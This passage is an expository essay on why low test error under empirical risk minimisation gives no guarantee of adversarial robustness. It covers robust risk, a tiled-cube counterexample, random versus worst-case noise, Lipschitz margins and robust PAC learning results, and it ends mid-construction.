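# Empirical risk minimisation and robustness: why good test accuracy gives no guarantee inside an epsilon-ball

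## Average error and worst-case error near a point

Most supervised machine learning is based on empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses, from a family of candidate models, the one with the lowest average loss on a set of labelled examples. A model is adversarially robust if it still gives the right answer after the most damaging small change to its input. Models trained by ERM can be very accurate on new inputs and still fail under changes too small for a person to notice. The two objectives look alike on paper, and most of the confusion about them comes from overlooking that robustness requires the right answer under every small change to an input, while ERM only minimises the average loss over examples.

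### What ERM minimises

A classifier h takes an input x, for instance an image stored as a list of d pixel values, and returns a label. Learning theory assumes a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y) of inputs and correct labels, the data distribution, and it assumes that the training examples and all future examples come independently from D. Nobody knows D itself. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is; the simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. (In practice engineers minimise a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, because minimising the raw count of mistakes is computationally intractable.) The standard risk of h is its average 0-1 loss over D:

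R(h) = P[ h(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) a fresh draw from D.

The clean accuracy is one minus this number. The empirical risk R̂(h) is the share of the n training examples that h gets wrong, and ERM chooses the h in a given class H with the smallest R̂(h).

Whether a low R̂ brings a low R with it is the question of generalisation. For one model fixed in advance the law of large numbers settles it. ERM, however, looks at the data first and chooses afterwards, and a class rich enough to fit any labelling whatever will always contain a model with no training errors, informative or not. What rescues ERM is uniform convergence: with enough examples, R̂ and R are close for every model in the class at once, and so for the chosen one too. How many examples that takes depends on the VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can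 split three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways and cannot do this for any four, so their VC dimension is 3. The standard generalisation bound then runs as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ α for every h in H, as soon as n ≥ C · (v + log(1/δ)) / α²,

where C is a constant. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives a more general version, of which this is the case without any perturbation. In words: if the class is not too rich and the sample is large, a model that rarely errs on the training set will rarely err on new draws from the same source.

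For large networks such bounds are usually too loose to yield a useful number, and practitioners rely on a held-out test set. Suppose a model gets 1% of 10,000 independent test examples wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expectation, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

R(h) ≤ (test error) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the square root is √(3.00 / 20,000), or about 0.012, so the standard risk is at most about 2.2% with 95% confidence. This strong guarantee holds for any data distribution, classifier and training method, provided that training didn't use the test examples. But it bounds only the total probability of a mistake. It gives no information about the model's answer on a particular image outside the test set, or on a test image with one pixel made slightly darker.

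### What robustness requires

Robustness is about those neighbouring points. The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm measures Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A value of ε means little unless the norm is specified. For example, an image in the MNIST set of handwritten digits has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which can be scaled to values from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 moves the image an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25 and an ℓ2 distance of 7. Turning one black pixel white moves it a distance of 1 under both norms.

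Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify the ℓ∞ norm by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not change its answer when no pixel changes by more than that. For MNIST they use a much larger radius, ε = 0.25, arguing that nearly every pixel is either ink or no ink and that people can easily read the altered digits. The mathematical analysis therefore assumes a choice of ball that rests on a judgement about the task.

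With the ball fixed, the robust risk is the probability that a fresh example has at least one point in its ball that the model gets wrong:

R_ε(h) = P[ some z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε has h(z) ≠ y ].

The robust accuracy is 1 − R_ε(h). Each ball contains its centre x, so R_ε(h) is never smaller than R(h), and the two are equal at ε = 0. Both objectives average over draws from D, but the robust one averages the worst-case loss in each ball, so a ball with one misclassified point adds as much to the risk as a ball in which every point is misclassified.

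The empirical robust risk is the share of training examples whose ε-ball contains an error. Robust ERM chooses the model in H that minimises this risk. Adversarial training approximates robust ERM by searching each ball for a point the model misclassifies and training on what it finds.

If someone could determine for each of 10,000 test examples whether its ball contained an error, Hoeffding's inequality would apply to the share of balls with errors just as before, and an observed share of 1% would again give a ceiling of 2.2%. This is hard to determine because a ball in a space of real numbers holds infinitely many points. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) remarks that it is unclear in general how a learner could evaluate the loss at all without extra assumptions about the model. A search that finds a misclassified point proves that the ball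 contains an error, but a search can also miss errors that exist, so robust accuracy measured by attacking a model is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Certifying a lower limit takes a proof about the model's behaviour over the whole ball.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The model has learned the training data" can mean that the model is right on the training points (the empirical risk is about zero) or that it is right throughout the balls around them (the empirical robust risk is about zero). Someone who deploys the model needs it to be right throughout the balls around fresh points, so the relevant quantity is the robust risk.

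A classifier that is correct throughout a ball is correct at its centre, but one that is correct at the centre can be wrong elsewhere in the ball. In the experiment that made the subject famous, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*) trained two small networks on MNIST until they made no training errors; the networks' test errors were 1.64% and 1.54%. The researchers then searched near each training image for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. Distortions averaging 0.058 for one network and 0.065 for the other reduced training accuracy to 0%. These figures are root-mean-square changes per pixel, equivalent to ℓ2 distances of roughly 1.6 and 1.8.

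When Szegedy and colleagues instead added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance than the adversarial one, both networks still made no errors. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to test a ball, because the misclassified points take up so little of it that one has to search for them deliberately. Szegedy and colleagues point out that earlier arguments about deep networks took for granted that networks are correct very close to a training example. People had argued instead over whether networks generalise to distant inputs, such as the same object from another angle.

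Extending a result from balls around training points to balls around fresh points requires a separate uniform-convergence argument for the robust loss. A small VC dimension of H does not by itself guarantee this convergence.

### Which label counts as correct

The formula for R_ε compares the model's prediction at z with y, the label of the original point x. This assumes that no change of size at most ε alters the correct label. The assumption is clearly true for a photograph changed by one grey level, but it can be false for larger balls or for tasks where a single symbol matters.

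Gourdeau and colleagues define the alternative for inputs that are strings of bits, where distance is the number of flipped bits. Let c be the function that gives the true label of every input. Under the usual definition, which they call constant-in-the-ball, an error is a point z in the ball around x with h(z) ≠ c(x). Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, an error is a point z in the ball with h(z) ≠ c(z), so the model has to match the true label at the perturbed point. Their clearest example is parity, where the label records whether a chosen set of positions contains an odd or an even number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. A model identical to c never makes a mistake, so its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0, yet its constant-in-the-ball risk at radius one is 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that if the ball grows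 to cover the whole space, the best model is a constant function under the usual definition and c itself under the exact one.

The usual definition can also make a model look more robust than it is. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, study conjunctions, rules that output 1 only if every bit on a list is 1, with all inputs equally likely. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits and the learned rule lists 40. A typical input has about 20 zeros among those 40 bits, so changing the model's answer takes about 20 flips on average, and the model looks very stable by that measure. But at most 4 flips change the true label to 1, and the model will nearly always still answer 0, which is then wrong. By their theorem, the average distance to a real misclassification is at most 5 flips.

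Almost everyone uses the constant-in-the-ball definition because evaluating it requires only the label of x and the ability to run the model. The exact-in-the-ball definition requires the true label at points that no one has labelled, and the data may not determine it. Gourdeau and colleagues give a case where the first two bits are equal in every example, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. No amount of data can distinguish these two rules, but flipping one of the two bits makes them disagree. If the true rule is picked by a coin toss, any learner has an expected exact-in-the-ball risk of at least one half at radius one. The constant-in-the-ball definition also works for noisy data, where the same x can have different labels and there is no true labelling function c. However, according to *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019), even the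 best possible classifier may then have a robust risk above zero.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, propose a revised definition of adversarial risk that falls between the two. It uses a reference classifier g, which for images would be human vision. A change counts as adversarial only if g gives the same label before and after it, and the model agrees with g before the change but not after. If the model was already wrong at x, the error counts towards the standard risk. Adversarial risk therefore measures only the additional error that the perturbation causes.

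The change in definition mainly affects whether accuracy and robustness conflict. A classifier is Bayes optimal if it gives the more probable label at every input, which achieves the lowest possible standard risk. Suggala and colleagues prove that if g is Bayes optimal, and the learner may choose among all possible functions, then any model that minimises standard risk plus any multiple λ of their adversarial risk is also Bayes optimal, so no accuracy is lost. Under the usual definition, they can prove this only with a margin condition, which requires that the Bayes optimal label almost never changes within distance ε of a data point. If no Bayes optimal rule meets that condition and λ is large enough, the minimiser is no longer Bayes optimal, and pursuing robustness reduces accuracy.

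In an experiment on artificial data, the inputs fill two squares in the plane, each a distance of 1 from the boundary between them. In each square 30% of the labels are flipped, so no classifier can have a standard risk below 0.3. Linear models trained on 100,000 examples for robustness in the usual sense keep a standard risk of 0.3 as long as ε is at most 1. For larger ε the risk can rise, though it stays at 0.3 when λ is small.

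Whether real images satisfy the margin condition is an empirical question. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies by Sharif and colleagues which suggest that CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, violates it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, but they leave the question open for the smaller radii that experiments typically use. At those radii the definitions probably agree on most images. According to Diochnos and colleagues, they agree when the model is right at x and the true label does not change nearby. The choice of definition therefore matters much more for claims about an unavoidable trade-off than for the failures that Szegedy and colleagues found, where a person sees the same digit before and after the perturbation.

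High accuracy does not guarantee robustness under the repaired definition either. For data in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution, Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier whose standard risk is within 0.02 of the optimum but whose adversarial risk, by their stricter definition, is at least 0.95.

### How the two objectives met

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the theory of ERM from the 1960s onwards, announcing their uniform convergence theorem in 1968 and publishing it in full in 1971. They wanted to know when performance on a sample is a good proxy for performance on the distribution it came from, and they did not consider an adversary. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the study of attacks on learning systems to 2004, when researchers produced the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters, and rejects the common belief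 that the field began in 2014. Papers as recent as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation. That credit is fair for the term "adversarial example", which they coined, and for the surprising result that imperceptible changes could defeat leading image networks, although Biggio and other colleagues observed the effect independently at about the same time.

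A year later Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the failure needs neither depth nor overfitting. A plain logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong once they perturbed each image within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25. They also observed that ordinary supervised training nowhere specifies that the chosen function should resist such changes, so that the requirement has to enter the training procedure somehow, and they described training on perturbed examples as minimising a worst-case error. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into the formulation that most later work uses. They grant that ERM has been very successful at finding classifiers with low standard risk, and then replace its objective with a min-max problem:

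minimise over θ the average over D of max { loss(θ, x + η, y) : ‖η‖ ≤ ε },

where θ stands for the model's parameters and η for the perturbation. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. With the 0-1 loss the quantity to minimise is exactly R_ε, and with n training examples in place of D the problem becomes robust ERM. A value near zero over D would mean a model robust to every perturbation in the chosen ball, whatever method an attacker used to find it.

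## Why low average error allows failure in every ball

The ball around a fresh example x contains an error if the model is wrong at x itself, or if it is right at x and wrong somewhere else in the ball. Both cannot happen for the same x, so the two probabilities add up to the robust risk:

R_ε(h) = R(h) + P[ h(x) = y, but h(z) ≠ y for some z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε ].

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) call the second term the boundary error. If a classifier outputs the sign of a continuous score, this term is the probability that x lies on the correct side of the decision boundary but within ε of it. A generalisation bound limits R(h) but not the boundary error, because the 0-1 loss at x depends on the model's answer only at x.

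The robust risk also has a geometric form. Suppose that every input has the same true label, and let E be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. The standard risk is the probability mass of E. The ball around x contains an error exactly when x lies within ε of E, so the robust risk is the mass of E after widening it by ε in every direction. With two classes, one widens each class's error region separately and weights the results by how common the classes are. Pydi and Jog (2022) use this form in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* and check that the widened set has a well-defined probability in ordinary d-dimensional space, which is not obvious. How much the widening adds depends on where E lies and how big it is, and a region of tiny mass can have a neighbourhood of mass 1.

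### A classifier with almost no errors and an error in every ball

In one dimension, a classifier can easily have low average error and still fail in every ε-ball. If it gives wrong answers on a very short interval every 2ε along a line, no point on the line is more than ε from an error, however short the intervals are. The result is more surprising in many dimensions because the wrong regions no longer have to be small compared with the gaps between them.

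Suppose x is uniformly distributed on the cube [0,1]^d, the true label is 0 everywhere, and cells of side 2ε tile the cube exactly. Each cell contains a smaller cube with the same centre and side 2εs, where s is between 0 and 1. The classifier h_s wrongly outputs 1 inside the smaller cubes and outputs 0 everywhere else.

Each smaller cube fills a fraction s^d of its cell, and all cells are alike, so the standard risk is s^d. For s = 0.9 and d = 100, the risk is about 0.0027%, or roughly one error in 37,600 examples.

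Every point x is within ε of the centre c of its cell in each coordinate, so c lies in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. Since h_s is wrong at c, every such ball contains an error and the robust risk is 1. Changing each coordinate by at most (1 − s)ε is enough to move any point in a cell into the smaller cube, so with s = 0.9 a radius of only ε/10 already gives a robust risk of 1. Widening the error region by ε/10 multiplies its mass by about 37,600.

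This works because volume in many dimensions is a product of many factors. A cube 90% as wide as its cell has 90% of the length in one dimension and 81% of the area in two, but almost none of the volume in a hundred. The errors here are also spread out evenly, but for some distributions every error region of a given mass grows in a similar way, wherever it lies.

The constant true label matters to the argument. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which x is uniform on [0,1] and the true label switches after every stretch of length ε. The perfect classifier then has a standard risk of 0 and a robust risk of 1, while a classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard and robust risk of 1/2. The true label changes inside the ball, as it does with parity in the previous section. In the tiled cube it never changes, so the two definitions of an error agree, and the classifier that always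 answers 0 has a standard and robust risk of 0.

### Is the example too contrived?

The tiled cube is a counterexample to the claim that low standard risk implies low robust risk. It is not a model of what trained networks look like, and nobody would set out to train h_s. But any bound on the robust risk that used only the standard risk, the radius, the dimension and the number of examples would also have to hold for h_s, so it could never fall below 1. A useful guarantee therefore needs more information about the model or the data. Montasser similarly concludes that the traditional theory does not explain when robust learning is possible.

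Ordinary network classes also contain functions like h_s, although whether training would ever find one is a separate question. With ε = 0.05 and d = 100 there are 10^100 cells, but a network does not have to store them one by one. It can compute the distance from each coordinate to the nearest cell centre with a zigzag function of 20 straight pieces, take the largest of the 100 distances and compare it with εs. About 2,000 rectified linear units (units that output the larger of their input and zero) plus a few hundred for the maximum are enough.

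More realistically, a single smooth boundary passes too close to the data. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) starts from a two-dimensional problem in which infinitely many straight lines separate two classes, and asks whether all of them are equally robust. A simpler case shows that they are not. One class is at (−1, 0), the other is at (1, 0), and the boundary is a line through the origin. A vertical line is a distance of 1 from each class. Tilting it by 89 degrees reduces that distance to about 0.017, but both classes are still on the correct side. The standard risk is 0 at every tilt short of 90 degrees. The paper uses this kind of example to argue that adversarial examples come from a boundary close to the data, whatever the dimension, and disputes the common view that high dimension itself causes them.

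That objection seems right about whether adversarial examples exist. High dimension still matters, because it makes them much harder to find by chance. The evidence that real networks' boundaries pass close to the data comes from searches such as the one by Szegedy and colleagues, not from the tiled cube.

### More data and larger test sets

The usual remedy for a model that fails is more data. Consider the class of classifiers h_s with 0 ≤ s < 1, where h_0 always outputs 0. The cubes where h_s is wrong lie inside the corresponding cubes for any larger s, so the class cannot produce all four labellings of any two points. Its VC dimension is therefore 1, which makes it very easy to learn by the standards of learning theory.

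Now train on n examples, all correctly labelled 0. Every h_s whose wrong cubes miss all n examples has an empirical risk of zero, and ERM may return any of them. More examples force s down and push the standard risk towards zero, exactly as the theory promises. But unless the learner happens to return h_0 itself, the robust risk is 1 for every n. Robust ERM, by contrast, would settle the matter with a single example, since every classifier in the class except h_0 makes an error in that example's ball. The data were sufficient all along, and only the objective was wrong. (Robust ERM does not do this well in every class.)

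A larger test set has the same limitation. On 10,000 independent test examples, h_s with s = 0.9 and d = 100 has about a 77% probability of a perfect score. On a million examples it makes about 27 mistakes, which lets the tester estimate the standard risk accurately and very precisely, at close to 0.003%. However, the standard risk is only the first term in the decomposition.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

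Adding random noise to the inputs does not help in the tiled cube, even though it tests points other than x. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has the same shape and size as a cell, so if the repeating pattern continues past the edges of the data, the wrong cubes fill a share s^d of the ball wherever its centre lies. A random point in the ball is therefore misclassified with the same probability as a fresh example, about 0.0027%. With d = 784, as in MNIST, that probability falls to about 10^−36.

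The same thing happens with a single flat boundary, where we can calculate the gap exactly. Take a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign gives the label. Suppose noise changes each coordinate by +ε or −ε, chosen by a coin toss. The changes mostly cancel, so the score typically shifts by about ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An adversary instead picks each sign to push the score in the same direction, so nothing cancels and the shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

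A colour image in CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If all the weights have the same size a, then:

random shift ≈ ε · a · √3,072 ≈ 55 εa

worst-case shift = ε · a · 3,072 = 3,072 εa

The worst-case shift is about 55 times larger than the shift from random noise, although no coordinate moves further in the worst case. The ratio between the two is largest, at √d, when all the weights are equal. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is 1 and random noise is as damaging as an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues base their explanation of adversarial examples on the worst-case formula, in which the shift grows in proportion to d while ε stays fixed. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derives a formal relation between robustness to random noise and robustness to attacks for linear classifiers.

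A noise test can be misleading. If an example's score differs from zero by a tenth of the worst-case shift, Hoeffding's inequality shows that random sign noise of full size ε changes its label with probability at most e^(−15.4), less than one in four million. But an adversary can change the label with a perturbation only slightly larger than ε/10.

Making the noise larger does not fix the method. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) considers a point at distance ε from a locally flat boundary, with noise drawn uniformly from a ball around it. The paper proves that the chance of crossing the boundary falls exponentially with the dimension, even when the noise is much larger than ε. For instance, if the noise is drawn from a Euclidean ball of radius 5ε in 3,072 dimensions, the part of this ball beyond the boundary fits inside a ball √0.96 times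 as wide, so it holds at most 0.96^1,536 of the original ball's volume, which is less than 10^−27.

A tester who can't expect to find errors by chance might still hope to remove them by training on noisy inputs. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 in four ways and measured its accuracy on clean images, under random noise and at the worst point an attack could find. The smaller ℓ∞ radius corresponds to roughly 8/255 of the brightness range, and the larger is about three times that. The figures are test accuracies averaged over five runs.

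| Training | Clean | Random noise, smaller radius | Random noise, larger radius | Worst point found, smaller radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| With random noise, smaller radius | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| With random noise, larger radius | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial, smaller radius | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Training with noise worked well against noise, raising accuracy from 57.6% to 89.9% at the larger radius. It gave almost no protection against the attack, even when the training noise was three times as large as the attack. The experiment used only one dataset and one attack, a search of seven gradient steps. But a stronger attack could only lower the accuracies in the last column, so the finding about noise training would still hold.

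Wang and colleagues argue that this is not a failure, because many disturbances, such as those from an imperfect medical scanner, are random. A model that withstands every perturbation of 80% of images but often fails under random noise on the other 20% could then be worse for patients than one that handles 95% of random perturbations overall. The average over the ball is the right quantity for that purpose. It is also an average over the distribution of noisy images, so ERM and its guarantees apply to it directly.

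### A margin large enough for the ball

What does close the gap is a limit on how fast the model's score can change. A score f is Lipschitz with constant L, under a chosen norm, if

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L ‖x − z‖ for all inputs x and z.

Write the two labels as +1 and −1 and let the classifier output the sign of f. The margin at an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the classifier is right and larger when the score is further from zero. If the margin exceeds Lε, then for every z in the ball

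y·f(z) ≥ y·f(x) − Lε > 0,

so the classifier is right throughout the ball. It follows that

R_ε(h) ≤ P[ y·f(x) ≤ Lε ].

The right-hand side depends only on the score at x, so it can be estimated from an ordinary test set. Suppose L is a proven Lipschitz constant for a fixed model, and 1% of 10,000 fresh test examples have a margin of at most Lε. The calculation from the previous section then gives a robust risk of at most about 2.2% with 95% confidence. There is no need to search the balls, because the Lipschitz constant limits how much the score can change anywhere inside them.

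For a linear score under the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest valid L is ‖w‖₁, and the condition is exact because an adversary can reach the boundary whenever the margin is ε‖w‖₁ or less. For a network, the condition is sufficient but often far from necessary, because L is set by the steepest slope anywhere and the slope near a given example may be much gentler. If two examples of opposite classes both have margins above Lε, their scores differ by more than 2Lε, so the examples must lie more than 2ε apart. Pydi and Jog similarly remark that the robust risk can be zero only if a gap of at least 2ε separates the two classes.

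ERM does not control L because the training loss depends only on the model's scores at the training points. If a linear model with weights w is trained on 1,000 images of 3,072 values each, there are at least 2,072 independent directions v with v·x = 0 for every training image x. Replacing w by w + tv, for any number t, leaves every training score and therefore the training loss unchanged. But ‖w + tv‖₁ grows without limit as t grows, so ever smaller perturbations are enough to cross the boundary. If fresh images also have no component along v, the standard risk does not change either. The tilted line was an example, since neither class varied along the second coordinate.

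Scaling up the score does not help, because only the ratio of margin to L matters. Multiplying f by ten lowers the logistic loss on examples the model already gets right, but it multiplies both the margins and L by ten. In the tiled cube, no continuous score that produces h_s can have a good ratio, because every correctly classified point lies within (1 − s)ε of an error and its margin is therefore at most L(1 − s)ε.

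One can limit L by penalising or restricting the weights. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, consider a network with k layers in which the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most A and the activation function has a slope of at most B. They use the fact that the output then changes by at most (AB)^k times the ℓ∞ distance between two inputs. This bound depends strongly on the depth but not on the number of units per layer. With A = 2, B = 1 and ten layers, the bound on L is 1,024, and the margin needed at ε = 8/255 is about 32. The true slope may be far smaller, but proving that takes more work.

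Xu and Mannor also recall earlier results that the support vector machine, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, is equivalent to minimising the training loss under worst-case perturbations of the training points. That robustness comes from the penalty, which plain ERM lacks. Without a penalty, the details of the training algorithm determine which of the many low-loss solutions gradient descent reaches. A small L may also require far more parameters than fitting the data does.

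### Why "Robustness and Generalization" is about standard risk

Xu and Mannor assume a kind of robustness and deduce from it that the standard risk is close to the training error. Their abstract calls robustness "a fundamental property for learning algorithms to work", but their result does not show that low standard risk implies robustness, which is the implication needed here.

Its definition divides the set of all labelled examples into K parts, chosen without looking at the training data. An algorithm is (K, τ)-robust if, whenever a training example and another example fall in the same part, the losses of the learned model on the two differ by at most τ. (Xu and Mannor write ε for this difference in loss.) For a loss between 0 and 1 they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

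|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ τ + √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The proof compares the share of training examples in each part with the true probability of that part. Both R and R̂ are average losses at unperturbed examples, so the theorem does not bound errors elsewhere in a ball.

The assumption also doesn't require the model to be right throughout a ball, because the parts can have any shape. Suppose an algorithm ignores its data and always returns h_s on the tiled cube. If one part contains all the wrong cubes and a second contains everything else, the loss is constant on each part, so the algorithm is (2, 0)-robust, with the best possible value of τ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the theorem correctly guarantees that training error and standard risk differ by at most 3 percentage points, but the robust risk is still 1. Xu and Mannor give a similar example, in which a rule cuts the input space into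 any K regions and takes a majority vote of the training labels in each. This rule is (2K, 0)-robust, however close the borders between regions come to the data.

Later in the paper they show that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". An algorithm is weakly robust if the average loss on a fresh sample is close to the training loss for all samples in some collection whose probability tends to 1. An attacker's perturbed examples can lie entirely outside that collection. Any learner whose standard risk approaches its training error meets the condition, including one that returns h_s.

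The argument can give a bound on the robust risk under a stronger assumption. Suppose the model is right everywhere within ε + ρ of every training example, and no two inputs in the same part are more than ρ apart. If a fresh example shares a part and a label with a training example, its whole ε-ball lies inside the larger ball around that training example, so the model is right throughout it. But this assumes robustness on the training set, which ERM does not provide, and it needs a great many parts. Cutting the 100-dimensional unit cube into cells of side 0.1 gives K = 10^100 parts, and the bound is uninformative until n is at least of that order.

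### The test distribution has moved

The robust risk can also be written as an ordinary risk under a different distribution. Let an adversary move every example by at most ε without changing its label, and call the resulting distribution D′. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) describes the set of distributions that one can reach by such moves as a ball of radius ε in the Wasserstein-∞ metric. Wasserstein metrics measure how far one has to move probability mass to turn one distribution into another, and the ∞ version counts only the longest move. Then

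R_ε(h) = the largest standard risk of h under any D′ within Wasserstein-∞ distance ε of D.

The proof has two steps. First, moving an example by at most ε can make it wrong only if its ball contained an error, so no D′ gives a risk above R_ε(h). Second, an adversary who moves every such example to an error in its ball reaches R_ε(h) exactly. Pydi and Jog give a rigorous proof, showing that for any decision region in a very broad class, a single well-behaved map can make all these moves at once. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) also expresses the adversarial risk as an ordinary risk under a shifted distribution.

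The standard bounds on R(h) require future examples to come from the same distribution D as the training examples, and the adversary breaks this assumption. In the tiled cube, it moves every example to the centre of its cell. All the probability then sits in a region with probability 0.0027% under D, where the risk is 1. The bound remains true for D but doesn't apply to the moved examples.

The Wasserstein-∞ metric has a hard cut-off, allowing any move up to ε and forbidding longer ones, so the best achievable robust risk is very sensitive to the data. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example with three equally likely classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where distance is the sum of the changes to the two coordinates and ε = 1. The adversary can move all three points to the origin, so no classifier can have a robust risk below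 2/3. If the third point is shifted left by any amount, however small, it can no longer meet the others, and the best achievable robust risk drops to 1/3. The best standard risk is 0 in both cases. Two data distributions that look the same in any finite sample can therefore differ greatly in how much robustness they allow. Kim and Kwon avoid the problem by replacing the cut-off with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance, so their results describe a different quantity.

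Protecting a model against every distribution in a Wasserstein-∞ ball around the training sample gives a guarantee for D only if the ball contains D. The radius must therefore be large enough for the training examples to reach every place where fresh ones can appear. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* cites the extreme case, in which inputs can be arbitrarily large and no finite radius is enough. At the small radii that people use for images, a model can be right throughout the ball around every training example and still be wrong on fresh examples.

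An ordinary shift in the data can be addressed by collecting examples from the new distribution and training on them. An adversary is harder to handle because the worst D′ depends on the model. Suppose we add the cell centres, correctly labelled 0, to the training set for the tiled cube. A classifier with the same pattern of wrong cubes, shifted by ε along every axis, gets all those centres right, but its standard risk is still s^d and every ball still contains an error. Adversarial training therefore has to search for new errors each time the model changes.

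## Distribution-free proofs: what can be learned when robustness is the objective

In the tiled cube, robust ERM found the right classifier from a single example, while ERM could fail however much data it had. But replacing the ordinary loss with the robust one is not enough in general, because in some classes robust ERM also fails with any amount of data. Two papers from August and September 2026 prove that a majority vote over many robust ERMs succeeds, and that in the worst case it needs only a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

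These results belong to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives n examples from an unknown distribution D. It learns the class H robustly if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a classifier ĥ with

R_ε(ĥ) ≤ R*_ε + α,

where R*_ε is the lowest robust risk that any member of H achieves. The same n must be enough for every D. In the realisable case some member of H has a robust risk of zero, so R*_ε = 0. The agnostic case makes no such assumption. The positive theorems below that concern exact robust learning allow any rule that assigns each input a set of permitted perturbations, and norm balls are a special case.

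### When uniform convergence still works

The uniform-convergence argument for ERM also applies to the robust loss, but with a different count in place of the VC dimension v. For each classifier in H, mark the examples whose ε-ball contains an error. Let v_ε be the largest number of examples that members of H can mark in every possible way. At ε = 0 this is just v. If v_ε is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ

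|R_ε(h) − R̂_ε(h)| ≤ α for every h in H, as soon as n ≥ C · (v_ε + log(1/δ)) / α²,

where R̂_ε is the empirical robust risk. Robust ERM then learns H, and what remains is to work out how much larger v_ε is than v.

For linear classifiers it is hardly larger at all. Recall that under the ℓ∞ norm the ball around x contains an error exactly when

y(w·x + b) ≤ ε‖w‖₁.

This is a linear inequality in the d + 1 numbers that make up yx and y, with threshold ε‖w‖₁. The sets of marked examples are therefore halfspaces in d + 1 dimensions, so v_ε is at most d + 2, whereas v is d + 1. For CIFAR-10 images, v_ε is at most 3,074 and v is 3,073. Other norms change only how we measure the size of w.

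Uniform convergence also works if each ball contains at most k points. On n examples, the robust loss then depends only on a classifier's answers at nk points or fewer. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v can label N points in at most (eN/v)^v ways when N is at least v. For the robust loss to mark n examples right or wrong in every combination, the class must produce at least 2^n labellings, so n can be at most of order v log k. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, credit this bound to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour.

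Strictly speaking, every ball around a digital image is finite. If each of the 3,072 values in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image can move by up to 8 levels, the image has at most 17^3,072 neighbours, and log₂ k is about 12,600. Uniform convergence therefore holds, but the resulting bound on v_ε is more than ten thousand times v.

### A class that no proper learner can learn

When the balls contain infinitely many points, v_ε can be infinite even if v is 1. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove this by construction in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. Every proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of H, also fails on their construction.

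Let x₁, …, x_m be points whose balls do not overlap. For each of the 2^m strings b of m bits, let h_b be a classifier that outputs +1 everywhere except at one point in the ball around each x_i for which the i-th bit of b is 1. At those exceptional points it outputs −1. None of them is an x_i, and no two classifiers have an exceptional point in common. With m = 2, for example, h₀₀ always outputs +1, h₁₀ has one exception near x₁, h₀₁ has one near x₂, and h₁₁ has one near each.

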